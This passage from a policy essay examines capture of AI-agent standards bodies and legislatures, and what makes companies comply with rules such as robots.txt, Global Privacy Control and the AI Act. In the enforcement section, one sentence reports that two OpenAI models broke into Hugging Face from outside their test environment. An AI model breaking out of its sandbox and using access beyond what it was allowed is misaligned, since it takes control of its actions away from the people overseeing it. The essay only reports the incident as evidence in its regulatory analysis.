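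The ruling's reasoning also applies to EN 18286, the AI standard on quality management, now that the Commission has cited it. The ruling improves the procedure but does not give the public a greater say. It even strengthens Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's objection to the AI Act because, under it, the private committees that decide how much error is acceptable are writing part of EU law.

On Scharpf's and Schmidt's three tests, the venues come out roughly as follows.

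| Venue | Say for those affected | Procedure | Results for those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Moderate: open to all, but few outsiders have the time | Strong | Strong on shared formats; uncertain where users' interests conflict |
| W3C | Weak to moderate: members vote, others may comment | Fairly strong | Mixed, as with EME |
| Legislature | Strong at home, almost none abroad | Moderate: public votes, some closed bargaining | Too early to judge for agents |
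| European standards organisations | Weak: mostly through national bodies | Moderate, and better since 2024 | Good on measurable safety; doubtful on questions of value |
| Company-founded protocol such as MCP | Weak | Weak | Strong for developers; unclear for everyone else |

A law that relies on an IETF protocol can gain some consent that it would otherwise lack. Suppose the EU required automated visitors to European websites to sign their requests, and accepted Web Bot Auth as the method. A volunteer archive in Nairobi would have had no vote for the Parliament and no seat in a European standards organisation, but it could have joined the Web Bot Auth mailing list for free, and the group would have had to answer its objections. However, the volunteers probably would not have known the list existed, since Africans make up about 3 per cent of the IETF's survey respondents.

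## How each venue can be captured

If someone from the Nairobi archive joined the Web Bot Auth mailing list, they would be arguing with people whose employers pay them to take part. That is a good reason to watch the group, but it does not show capture. A group is captured when the parties its rules should restrain control the rulemaking.

An engineer from Cloudflare may argue for a clause because it helps Cloudflare, because it is right, or for both reasons. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore be able to point to a text that changed in a company's favour, and to some evidence that the company's control, rather than a good argument, caused the change.

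One American case had strong evidence of capture. In the early 1970s McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for a device that shuts off a boiler when its water runs low. One of its vice-presidents was also vice-chair of the committee that interpreted the relevant part of the boiler code for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He and the committee's chair helped to draft a question to the society about a rival's design. The chair then wrote the answer, which implied that the design was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it to discourage customers from buying the rival's device. The rival, Hydrolevel, sued, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under competition law. Complaints about the bodies that write rules for AI agents usually rest on much weaker evidence.

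### Time and standing at the IETF and the W3C

The most obvious way to gain influence at the IETF is to pay people to work on it full-time. Bucknall and colleagues note that technology companies employ some participants to do this, and that people from a handful of companies proposed many of the key protocols. They also cite an analysis of 2010 to 2019 in which the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32 and 42 per cent of RFC drafts. That figure counts people, not employers, and a small minority does much of the work in most voluntary organisations.

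A well-known engineer's name can help a draft get published at the IETF. When many drafts arrived at once, the IETF's announcement emails used to replace some authors' names with "et al.", which sometimes hid a prominent engineer's name. Timothy Simcoe and Dave Waguespack used this practice to estimate the effect of status in *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011). They estimated that visible names explained up to three-quarters of the gap in publication between high-status and low-status authors. The effect disappeared for drafts that had passed an earlier screening and received more scrutiny. A company can't buy this kind of reputation directly, but it can pay an engineer to attend for ten years and build one.

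At the W3C, 20 of the 397 organisations in the members-only groups supplied half of the representatives counted by Xavier and colleagues. Each organisation has one vote, but Xavier and colleagues think that sending several people can make support look broader than it is and help an organisation defend its position. They add that editing specifications and chairing groups, which they did not count, may matter too. Both probably do, because others have to argue for changes to whatever the editor wrote first, and at the IETF the chair decides when the group has dealt with an objection.

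### Who proposed the agent protocol

Eight people presented the case for an agent protocol group in Vienna in July 2026. The IETF minutes list three from Huawei, two from Cisco, and one each from Nokia, China Mobile and Alibaba, but mark these affiliations as provisional. Most of these companies build or run networks, and the presenters were proposing a new layer between agent applications and the protocols that carry their data. Mark Nottingham asked why building this into a protocol would be better than managing it at the endpoints. Richard Barnes suggested it looked like a problem for applications. Two of the presenters also took the notes from which a chair compiled the minutes.

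The list of presenters is good evidence of who wanted the work, and network companies have an obvious interest in agents needing something new from network protocols. That could look like capture, but attendees rejected the proposed scope by three to one, which is good evidence that the presenters did not control the outcome. The minutes also cover the critics' arguments at length.

### The dispute over encryption in TLS

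Daniel J. Bernstein's appeals are a harder case. They concern TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Browsers and servers have begun to protect connections with a hybrid of two methods, so an attacker has to break both. The older method is based on elliptic curves, and the newer one, ML-KEM, should withstand quantum computers. A draft in the IETF's TLS group specifies ML-KEM alone.

Bernstein objects that this removes a safeguard. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, another method that had reached the late rounds of the same US government competition as ML-KEM. He also believes the National Security Agency (NSA) is influencing the process. According to a post in the cryptography mailing list thread *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, the agency's requirements call for the newer methods alone, so companies that sell to the government want a document to cite. On the working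 group's list, Bernstein argued that serving the NSA's purchasing needs would violate the IETF's policy of working to mitigate mass surveillance.

The NSA has captured a standard before. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen the constants in a government standard for generating random numbers could have kept a secret key that predicted its output. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had written the standard and become its sole editor. The government withdrew the standard in 2014.

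In the TLS group, two chairs called for views on the draft on 1 April 2025. Two weeks later, after about 40 messages, they declared that the group had agreed to adopt it. The third chair had stood aside because she was an author. In June, Bernstein's *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025) told the area directors that the chairs had erred in their procedure and their conclusion. He then appealed to the steering group, the IESG. The IESG (2025) found no process failure by the area directors but declined to rule directly on the adoption. The two directors concerned took no part in its decision.

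Bernstein appealed again, and the IESG answered within about two weeks. A further review of the messages, done at the IESG's request, supported the chairs' finding of rough consensus. Bernstein then took the dispute to the Internet Architecture Board in *Complaint to IAB regarding a declaration of consensus* (Bernstein, 2026), where he also argued that the draft fell outside the group's charter. The board denied his most recent appeal on 30 June 2026.

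By then the group was in last call, and the chairs had put Bernstein under moderation, so his messages could wait up to two working days for approval. Bernstein also says the chairs blocked his objection to a companion draft on signatures, and he has named 14 people, including himself, who opposed both drafts. In the same cryptography thread, one participant complained that public campaigns had solicited "knee-jerk" objections from people who took no part in the group. Another pointed out that the draft is informational and recommends nothing, so anyone who thinks it is a bad idea does not have to implement it. The chairs declared consensus on 19 July and asked the steering group to publish the draft.

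Bernstein's best point is about procedure. Rough consensus depends on whether the group answered the objections, and the steering group's first reply did not address that question. His charge about the NSA is weaker. The agency clearly wants the document, but standards bodies for mobile and wireless networks also asked for it, and asking for a standard does not give a customer control over the people who write it. In the random-number case, a leaked record showed who wrote the standard. Without similar evidence here, it is safer to conclude that a large buyer created demand and the chairs handled a persistent critic badly.

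### Refusing to build

A company that owns a browser can veto a standard by refusing to implement it. In 2009 Ian Hickson, the editor of the HTML5 standard, gave up trying to name a video format that every browser must support, because Apple would not ship the free format, Theora, and Mozilla and Opera would not license its patented rival, H.264. The working group could have voted for either format, but video still would not have played in every browser.

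Companies have the same veto over rules for agents. A definition of AI answers that Google and Microsoft refused to honour would do little for publishers, so those companies have a lot of influence in the AI Preferences group even if they hold no chair. They can also agree on a format among themselves, as they did with Anthropic and OpenAI in October. A company can often block a rule it dislikes by refusing to build what the rule requires, but refusing doesn't let it write the rule it wants. It may have good reasons to refuse. Mozilla did, because it could not have passed a licence on to everyone who reused its code.

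### Counting the European committee

JTC 21, the joint committee that writes Europe's AI standards, does not publish its membership, so the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages for people who said they belonged to it, or whose colleagues said so. The watchdog's report, *Bias baked in* (2025), identified 143 people. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from academia and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

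In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission put the committee's membership at more than 200, agreed that industry was the majority, and called this a "functional feature" of technical standards. But a year later, in its reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire run by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness. According to the questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

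The two counts may not conflict. Company employees were only 38 per cent of the Observatory's sample, and it found a majority only by adding consultants. If consultants described themselves as independents in the questionnaire, both results could be correct, and the dispute would be about whom the consultants work for. Outsiders can't check this, because the questionnaire's results are on an internal platform and consultants need not disclose their clients.

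How companies use their seats matters more than how many they have. A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert told the Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced much the same opinion and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. They must present the position their national committee has agreed on, but they can also help shape it.

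The fight over quality management is the best evidence of an attempt to steer a text. A Microsoft employee had edited an existing ISO standard, ISO/IEC 42001. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt it as the way to meet the AI Act. But the standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas under the Act, risk means risk to people's health, safety and rights. The expert said companies could have weighed human rights against profit under the ISO definition.

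The attempt failed when JTC 21's experts went through the text line by line and the Commission ruled the ISO standard unsuitable, so the committee wrote EN 18286 instead. The Observatory says the argument delayed the work by over a year, and some of its sources suspected that companies wanted the delay. They may have, but they also had an honest reason to prefer a single worldwide standard.

Other participants have some power. A small-business organisation, SBS, chairs the working group on quality and risk management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. The EU pays the consumer body ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, and the trade unions €366,000. But only the national bodies vote on the final text.

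### Access to the drafting of the Code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gave companies a more direct way to influence the rules, because the model providers it would bind had their own workshops with the chairs who were drafting it. Other stakeholders took part in the consultations, but Corporate Europe Observatory complained in January 2025, during the drafting, that they were left out of these workshops.

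At least one change favored the companies. The second draft, in December 2024, required signatories to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks they might consider, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested. Discrimination is not among the four risks that the final Code requires every signatory to address.

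This looks like the product of privileged access, but the chairs could have reached the same result from the text of the Act alone. The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a small, simple model can discriminate too. Providers did not get everything they wanted, since Meta thought the final version went too far and did not sign it. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without a record of what the companies asked for in the workshops. Separate meetings may have been sensible, because only the providers know how they test their models, but the Commission could have published full minutes.

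### Money and drafting in legislatures

Companies approach legislators more openly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the watchdog Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

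Campaign money is much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. The Center, which advocates tighter rules on election spending, says the donors want to elect candidates who will advance their preferred policies.

Those policies differ, so the total is a poor guide to which ones the money supports. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, while Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have funded a group that opposes strict state regulation. Both sides were trying to influence the rules for their own industry, but their aims conflict, so they can't both have captured Congress.

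Companies also supply legislators with text and hire their staff. In 2013 the *New York Times* obtained emails showing that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill on derivatives. Congress enacted a version the next year. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that when a US senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for that senator fell by about 24 per cent. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, so clients had evidently been paying for access.

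For AI, the easiest change to trace is in California's SB 1047, the safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. That July, Anthropic sent legislators a public letter asking them to drop a proposed state agency and to stop the state from penalising a developer's safety practices before any catastrophe had occurred. In August an Assembly committee removed the agency from the bill and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said the amendments responded to Anthropic's requests, though not to all of them.

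Anthropic helped to weaken a bill that would have regulated it. Whether that was capture depends on what one thinks of its advice. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew enough to prescribe safety practices in detail, which was a respectable view in 2024, and Wiener was free to reject the advice. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the amended bill. The public can compare Anthropic's letter with the amendments and decide, but can't check the Code's workshops in the same way.

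### What outsiders can see and undo

| Venue | What outsiders can see | What they usually can't see | What can undo a captured rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Drafts, mailing lists, appeals and the replies | Employers' instructions; consultants' clients | Appeal; a rival standard; implementers who ignore it |
| European AI standards committee | The draft at the comment stage | Members' employers, agendas and minutes | The Commission, by refusing or withdrawing citation; objections from governments or the European Parliament |
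| EU code of practice | Successive drafts | What providers asked for in their workshops | The Commission, by withdrawing approval |
| US Congress | Bills, votes and quarterly lobbying totals | What lobbyists asked for; donors to some political groups | Voters; a later Congress; courts, on constitutional grounds |

The IETF keeps the best record of attempts to influence it. Bernstein's allegations are easy to assess, at least partly, because his complaints and the replies are public. American lobbying reports give the amount spent and often the bills concerned, but not what the lobbyist wanted done with those bills.

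The European committee is the most closed of the four, although its standards acquire legal effect. Under its code of conduct, participants may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. The Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry. The Commission argued in its February 2026 reply that releasing preparatory papers would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules that bind its own expert groups, saying they would exclude every company that makes AI systems. The Ombudsman was not fully satisfied, and noted in an April 2026 letter that the EU's highest court had ruled on access to finished standards but not to minutes or lists of participants. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), published in November, found no maladministration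 but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

An IETF appeal goes to people from the same community, and it is better at correcting a skipped step than a bad judgement. The stronger protection against capture is that nobody has to use the resulting standard. A law that required a particular protocol would remove this protection and make the protocol's working group more valuable to capture.

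Courts can help when a company abuses a standards body to hurt a competitor, as they did for Hydrolevel. They will not strike down a statute merely because a lobbyist drafted it. Voters can remove the legislators who passed it, but few people choose a representative because of a clause on AI agents.

Karen Yeung and a colleague, Shaw, propose that the Commission, rather than the standards bodies, oversee politically contested digital standards as "common specifications", according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The drafting would then fall under the EU's rules on public access to documents. Companies would still lobby the Commission, and its own appointments have drawn complaints. In a case the Ombudsman published in November 2026, four civil society organisations alleged a conflict of interest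 in the Commission's choice of a Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence.

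## What makes companies comply

A rule that no company has captured can still fail if companies ignore it. Whether they comply depends largely on what the rule costs them, as two small games illustrate. In each game, two companies that run AI agents decide at the same time whether to comply, and each cares only about its own payoff.

In the first game, the two companies only need to use the same format. Each must choose one of two places on its website to publish its agent's public key. If they choose the same place, websites can find both keys and each company gets 2; otherwise each gets 0. A company that expects its rival to use place A gets 2 by using A and 0 by using B, so it uses A. Once both use A, neither gains by switching, so nobody has to police them. The same payoffs can also keep both companies on a worse format, because a company that switches alone gets 0.

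In the second game the rule limits how many pages an agent may read on a website, so following it costs money. If both companies honour the rule, websites leave their pages open and each company gets 3. If only one ignores it, that company gets 4 and its rival gets 0. If both ignore it, websites put up barriers and each gets 1. One company's payoffs look like this:

| | Rival honours the rule | Rival ignores the rule |
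|---|---|---|
| Company honours the rule | 3 | 0 |
| Company ignores the rule | 4 | 1 |

Ignoring the rule pays 1 more whatever the rival does. Both companies therefore ignore it and get 1 each, although both would prefer 3.

If a company that ignores the rule has a chance p of being caught and fined F, its expected fine is pF. Honouring the rule is then better against a rival who honours it if 3 > 4 − pF, and against a rival who ignores it if 0 > 1 − pF. Both conditions reduce to pF > 1. A fine of 5 deters a company that expects to be caught more than one time in five, and a fine of 2 deters only if the chance is above one in two. A fine below 1 never deters, even if detection is certain.

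Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes keep to a rule without the threat of a fine. If one company breaks the rule and its rival ignores the rule from then on, the first company's payoff rises by 1 today and falls by 2 in every later round. But the rival has to notice the breach, and the party harmed is often a small website that can only respond by blocking the agent.

### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

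Browser privacy signals provide a fairly clean test of what makes companies comply, because two nearly identical formats had very different outcomes. Researchers proposed one of them, Do Not Track, in 2009. A browser with the setting on added "DNT: 1" to each request, asking websites and advertisers not to track the user. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, every major browser adopted it but no legislature gave it legal force.

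The W3C formed a working group in 2011 to define what a company that received the signal should do. In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, an American advertising trade body, promised at a White House event that its members would honour the signal. Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting data about people's browsing, but advertisers meant only to stop using the data to choose advertisements and would keep collecting it for purposes such as measurement.

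That May, Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send the signal by default. Advertisers replied that a default did not express a user's choice, so they need not respect it. The objection had merit, but they also had a financial interest in making it, since a signal that few people switched on would have cost them much less. The Alliance left the working group in 2013, and Yahoo stopped honouring the signal in 2014. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 and published its text as a note, not a standard, because too few companies had adopted it.

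A 2013 California law required websites to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track, but they could lawfully disclose that they ignored it. In the terms of the second game, p × F for ignoring the signal was zero.

Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, is just as simple, with the browser sending "Sec-GPC: 1". Its backers included Mozilla, the *New York Times* and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The difference was that the California Consumer Privacy Act already gave people the right to stop a business selling or sharing their personal information, and regulations made under it in 2020 required businesses to treat a browser signal as a valid use of that right. "Sale" already had a legal definition, so nobody had to agree on what "tracking" meant.

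*One String to Rule Them All* (2026), a study of the codes websites use to pass on consent, lists the businesses the act covers: those that earn at least $25 million a year, share or sell the personal data of at least 100,000 Californians a year, or make at least half their revenue from selling such data. The duty doesn't stop a covered website from sending data to a "service provider" whose contract forbids it to use the data for its own purposes.

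In August 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million after California's attorney general accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. A settlement binds only the company that signs it, but other retailers could see from this one how the attorney general read the law. Healthline, a health website, paid $1.55 million in July 2025, and the retailer Tractor Supply paid $1.35 million that September. In February 2026 Disney agreed to pay $2.75 million, partly because it had applied the signal only to the device that sent it, even when customers were logged in.

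These sums are small for such companies. Suppose a retailer earns $500,000 a year by selling the data of people who have opted out. A fine of $1.35 million deters it only if it thinks its chance of being caught is above 37 per cent. But that chance may be fairly high, because anyone can switch on the opt-out signal, open the website and watch which outside companies receive data.

Hausladen and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, sent the Global Privacy Control opt-out signal to more than 11,000 popular sites. By spring 2024, about 45 per cent of the sites that kept a machine-readable record of users' privacy choices recorded the opt-out correctly. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) examined a code that websites pass to advertising companies, in which "Y" means that the user has opted out. Some sites still sent "N" after receiving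 the signal, which broke California law.

*Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025) found that only 64 bank websites respected the signal and 1,454 let outside companies set cookies. Banks are an unfair test, because much of their data falls under federal financial privacy law instead of California's act.

Legal force seems to have raised compliance from very little to less than half among the sites that could be measured. Other states have since followed California. *Technical Report* (2025) counts four that required businesses to honour the signal by November 2025. From January 2027, California will also require browsers to offer it.

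### How often AI companies obey robots.txt

A website uses robots.txt to make a request, and the AI company decides whether to honour it. The evidence on how often companies comply has improved, but much of it comes from companies that sell protection against bots.

TollBit (2025), which sells bot monitoring and charges AI companies for access to publishers' pages, reported that 3.3 per cent of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the last quarter of 2024 and 13.26 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday reported that TollBit's figure for the last quarter of 2025 was 30 per cent, with ChatGPT the highest at 42 per cent. TollBit gains from publishers' alarm, and some of the rise probably reflects more sites banning bots, which increases the share of requests that go to banned pages even when the bots have not changed.

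TollBit's figures for the first half of 2026 use a different measure, so they do not show an improvement. According to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026), about 15 per cent of the page fetchers identified on European sites reached banned pages. A page fetcher loads a page when a user asks an assistant a question. ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's fetcher, reached banned pages on nearly half of the European sites that named it in their robots.txt files. Far fewer sites name the newer fetchers, so those fetchers have fewer chances to break a rule.

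University researchers have used more controlled methods. Cui, Zha and colleagues, in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, collected robots.txt files from 582,281 domains and studied 18 AI bots. They also ran their own web server, banned ChatGPT-User from some of its pages, and saw the bot fetch those pages anyway. At the time, OpenAI promised in its documentation that the bot would obey such bans.

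In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested several companies' search agents between September and November 2026. They set up two websites, asked each agent questions that only those sites could answer, and read the server logs. Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9 per cent of its page requests. OpenAI's and xAI's never requested it. The files on the test sites banned nothing, so the experiment did not test whether fetchers obey a ban, but a fetcher that never reads the file can obey one only by accident. All of the fetchers ignored Retry-After, the header by which an overloaded server asks a visitor to wait.

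ScalePost, which sells data on how AI products use publishers' pages, found that 0.15 per cent of about a billion requests by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were for robots.txt (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*). This figure doesn't measure compliance, because a crawler can read the file once and then fetch thousands of pages while following its rules.

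Some companies openly decline to follow robots.txt when a user triggers the fetch. On 9 December 2025, OpenAI removed its promise that ChatGPT-User would follow the file, and it now states that robots.txt rules "may not apply". Perplexity takes the same position, and Google documents that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic states that all its bots follow it.

The argument for exempting user-requested fetches from robots.txt is that nobody expects a person with a browser to read the file, and the fetcher stands in for that person. The standard was written for crawlers and doesn't cover such fetches. But Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep the pages they fetch and use them to answer other people's questions, which is a good reason to doubt the argument. The publisher sees one request, while an unknown number of people get answers from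 the stored copy, which is much closer to what a crawler does.

A company can also obey robots.txt and still get the blocked pages from somebody else. Cui and colleagues found 5,880 conflicts between sites' rules for AI companies' own bots and their rules for the crawler of Common Crawl, a non-profit whose collections AI developers use. The training opt-out that four companies backed in October 2026 has the same gap. Paul Bannister of the advertising company Raptive, quoted by Abu-Fadel, called it "window dressing" because the companies had not promised to avoid material from third-party scrapers.

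### What makes a voluntary standard bind

The quickest way to penalize a company for ignoring a standard is for another party to refuse it service. Cloudflare's network covers more than 20 per cent of web domains. Since 15 September 2026, it has blocked training crawlers and agents by default on pages with advertisements, for domains new to its service. It also removes "Verified" status from bots that abuse its signals about permitted uses, a penalty it describes as a deterrent.

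The certificates that let browsers confirm a website's identity offer a precedent. The companies that issue them follow rules agreed in an industry forum, and browser makers can stop trusting an issuer that breaks the rules. In 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a large issuer, after a series of compliance failures. Entrust would have struggled to sell certificates that the most popular browser rejected.

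Blocking works only on visitors a site can recognise. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's fetcher presented itself as an ordinary browser and sent a median of six requests per question, from more than a thousand networks. Web Bot Auth signatures would help sites recognise honest agents, but xAI would have to choose to sign. Blocking can also hurt the site. According to Rutgers and Wharton research cited by PPC Land, news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

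Contracts can also make companies comply, and can do so more precisely. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard require shops that take their cards to follow a private security standard, PCI DSS. No general law obliges most shops to follow it, but a shop that refuses can be charged fees or lose the ability to take cards. A payment network could similarly accept purchases only from agents that prove their user's authority with an agreed token. A website that anyone can open without an account is less able to bind its visitors by contract. In 2024 a federal judge in California held that Meta's terms did not forbid Bright Data, a data company, from collecting public pages while logged out.

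A company can also bind itself by making a public promise. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, including a false statement that a company follows a voluntary code. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million after the FTC accused it of placing tracking cookies in Apple's Safari browser while telling users that Safari's settings would stop them. The FTC also alleged that Google had misrepresented its compliance with an advertising industry code.

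This route has two weaknesses. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, and it could fine Google only because Google was already under an order from an earlier case. The route also depends on companies making promises they could break. When OpenAI deleted its commitment on ChatGPT-User, it removed a statement that a regulator might have held against it, while a company that still promises to respect robots.txt keeps that legal risk.

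Finally, a statute or code can cite the standard, as California's regulations did in effect for Global Privacy Control and as the EU's code of practice does for robots.txt. Some IETF participants want to avoid this. In *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*, a message to an IETF mailing list, a veteran of the Internet Archive argued that adding AI terms to robots.txt would invite lawmakers to write them into legislation. The worry is reasonable for an archive, which copies pages on a large scale for the public's benefit. A company may also resist a harmless format at the IETF because it expects a legislature to make the format compulsory later.

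### Robots.txt and unidentified agents in court

American courts have given robots.txt little legal force. The publisher Ziff Davis sued OpenAI, arguing in part that ignoring its robots.txt files circumvented a technical barrier, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed that claim. The file contains a request to stay away but does not block visitors, and the judge compared it to a "keep off the grass" sign.

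A machine-readable refusal has more legal force under the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining, so its wording matters. In 2024 an Amsterdam court held that a publisher's robots.txt file, which barred several named AI bots, did not reserve the publisher's rights against HowardsHome, a news-monitoring company whose bot the file did not name.

The main American case on agents concerns Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, whose assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon tried to block it and sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) explains that the dispute centred on Perplexity's decision not to send a User-Agent string identifying its AI agent. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026), Amazon also complained that Comet sent sensitive data to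 Perplexity's servers.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1980s anti-hacking statute that prohibits unauthorised access to computers. It had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform could revoke a third party's access even where users had shared their passwords. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), access after a cease-and-desist letter was therefore unauthorised. A district judge agreed with Amazon in March 2026 and issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until trial.

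The Ninth Circuit vacated the order on 4 August. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), no federal appeals court had applied the CFAA to AI agents before. The court reasoned that the user had "accessed" Amazon through their own computer, and that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an agent. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

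The decision does not give agents a general right to enter websites unannounced. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the ruling is narrow. The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, including tort law, and sent the case back to the district court. According to a footnote, Amazon may still regulate access through the terms it sets for its users.

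That leaves Amazon with contract claims against its own customers. It could close the account of anyone who shops with an unidentified agent, but shops are reluctant to sue or ban their customers. The law professor Eric Goldman, who published McCarthy's article on his blog, adds that courts may now examine how much an agent's maker helps its users, and treat the maker as the responsible party once that help passes a threshold that nobody has yet set. The court's reasoning would apply less easily, for instance, to an agent that runs mostly on its maker's servers than it did to Comet.

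An agent does not break the American anti-hacking statute merely by hiding what it is. If a legislature wants agents to identify themselves to websites, it will probably have to pass a law requiring it.

### Enforcement under the AI Act and SB 53

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and restrict a model's access to the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 3 August 2026).

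Fines are a substantial threat to a large company. A company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If ignoring a duty would save it €30 million, a 5 per cent chance of that fine is enough to cancel the saving. The difficulty is making a fine that likely, because the unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) and has to oversee companies that employ thousands.

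The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described accidents at AI laboratories as the first real test of the rules. A fine by December would have been very quick for an EU digital law. The Commission opened its Digital Services Act case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later.

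One of the accidents showed how much the regulator depends on others to report them. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports his complaint and describes new reporting channels that may help, with one each for the public, companies that build on others' models, and whistleblowers.

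Enforcement against high-risk systems depends largely on national authorities. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 EU member states had notified the Commission of the contact point they were supposed to set up by August 2025. The duties on high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so the delay has done little harm yet.

California's SB 53 is weaker on paper. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the large developers with the heaviest duties under the law. By the calculation in the second game, this penalty would not deter a developer from a single breach worth more than $1 million to it, even if detection were certain. Releasing a model a week before a rival could easily be worth that much.

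The published framework may do more than the penalty to make companies comply. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had first published its framework voluntarily in 2023, but SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one and follow it, so OpenAI cannot simply delete its framework the way it deleted its promise about ChatGPT-User.

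### Operators beyond a regulator's reach

A law can cover foreign companies, as the AI Act does, more easily than regulators can collect fines from them. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the web, more than €90 million in total between 2022 and 2024. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, disputed their jurisdiction and carried on. The pressure a fine puts on a company to comply depends on how much the regulator can actually collect, which may be close to nothing if the company has no European assets.

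A regulator may have more success with a foreign company that needs a local intermediary. Apple and Google do a lot of business in Italy, so an Italian regulator could press them to drop an app even if its developer rejected the regulator's jurisdiction, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did in January 2025. DeepSeek's app disappeared from both companies' Italian stores that month, a day after Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it used personal data. The authority did not order DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data until the day after the removal, so the order cannot have caused it. People could still run DeepSeek's open models on their own computers.

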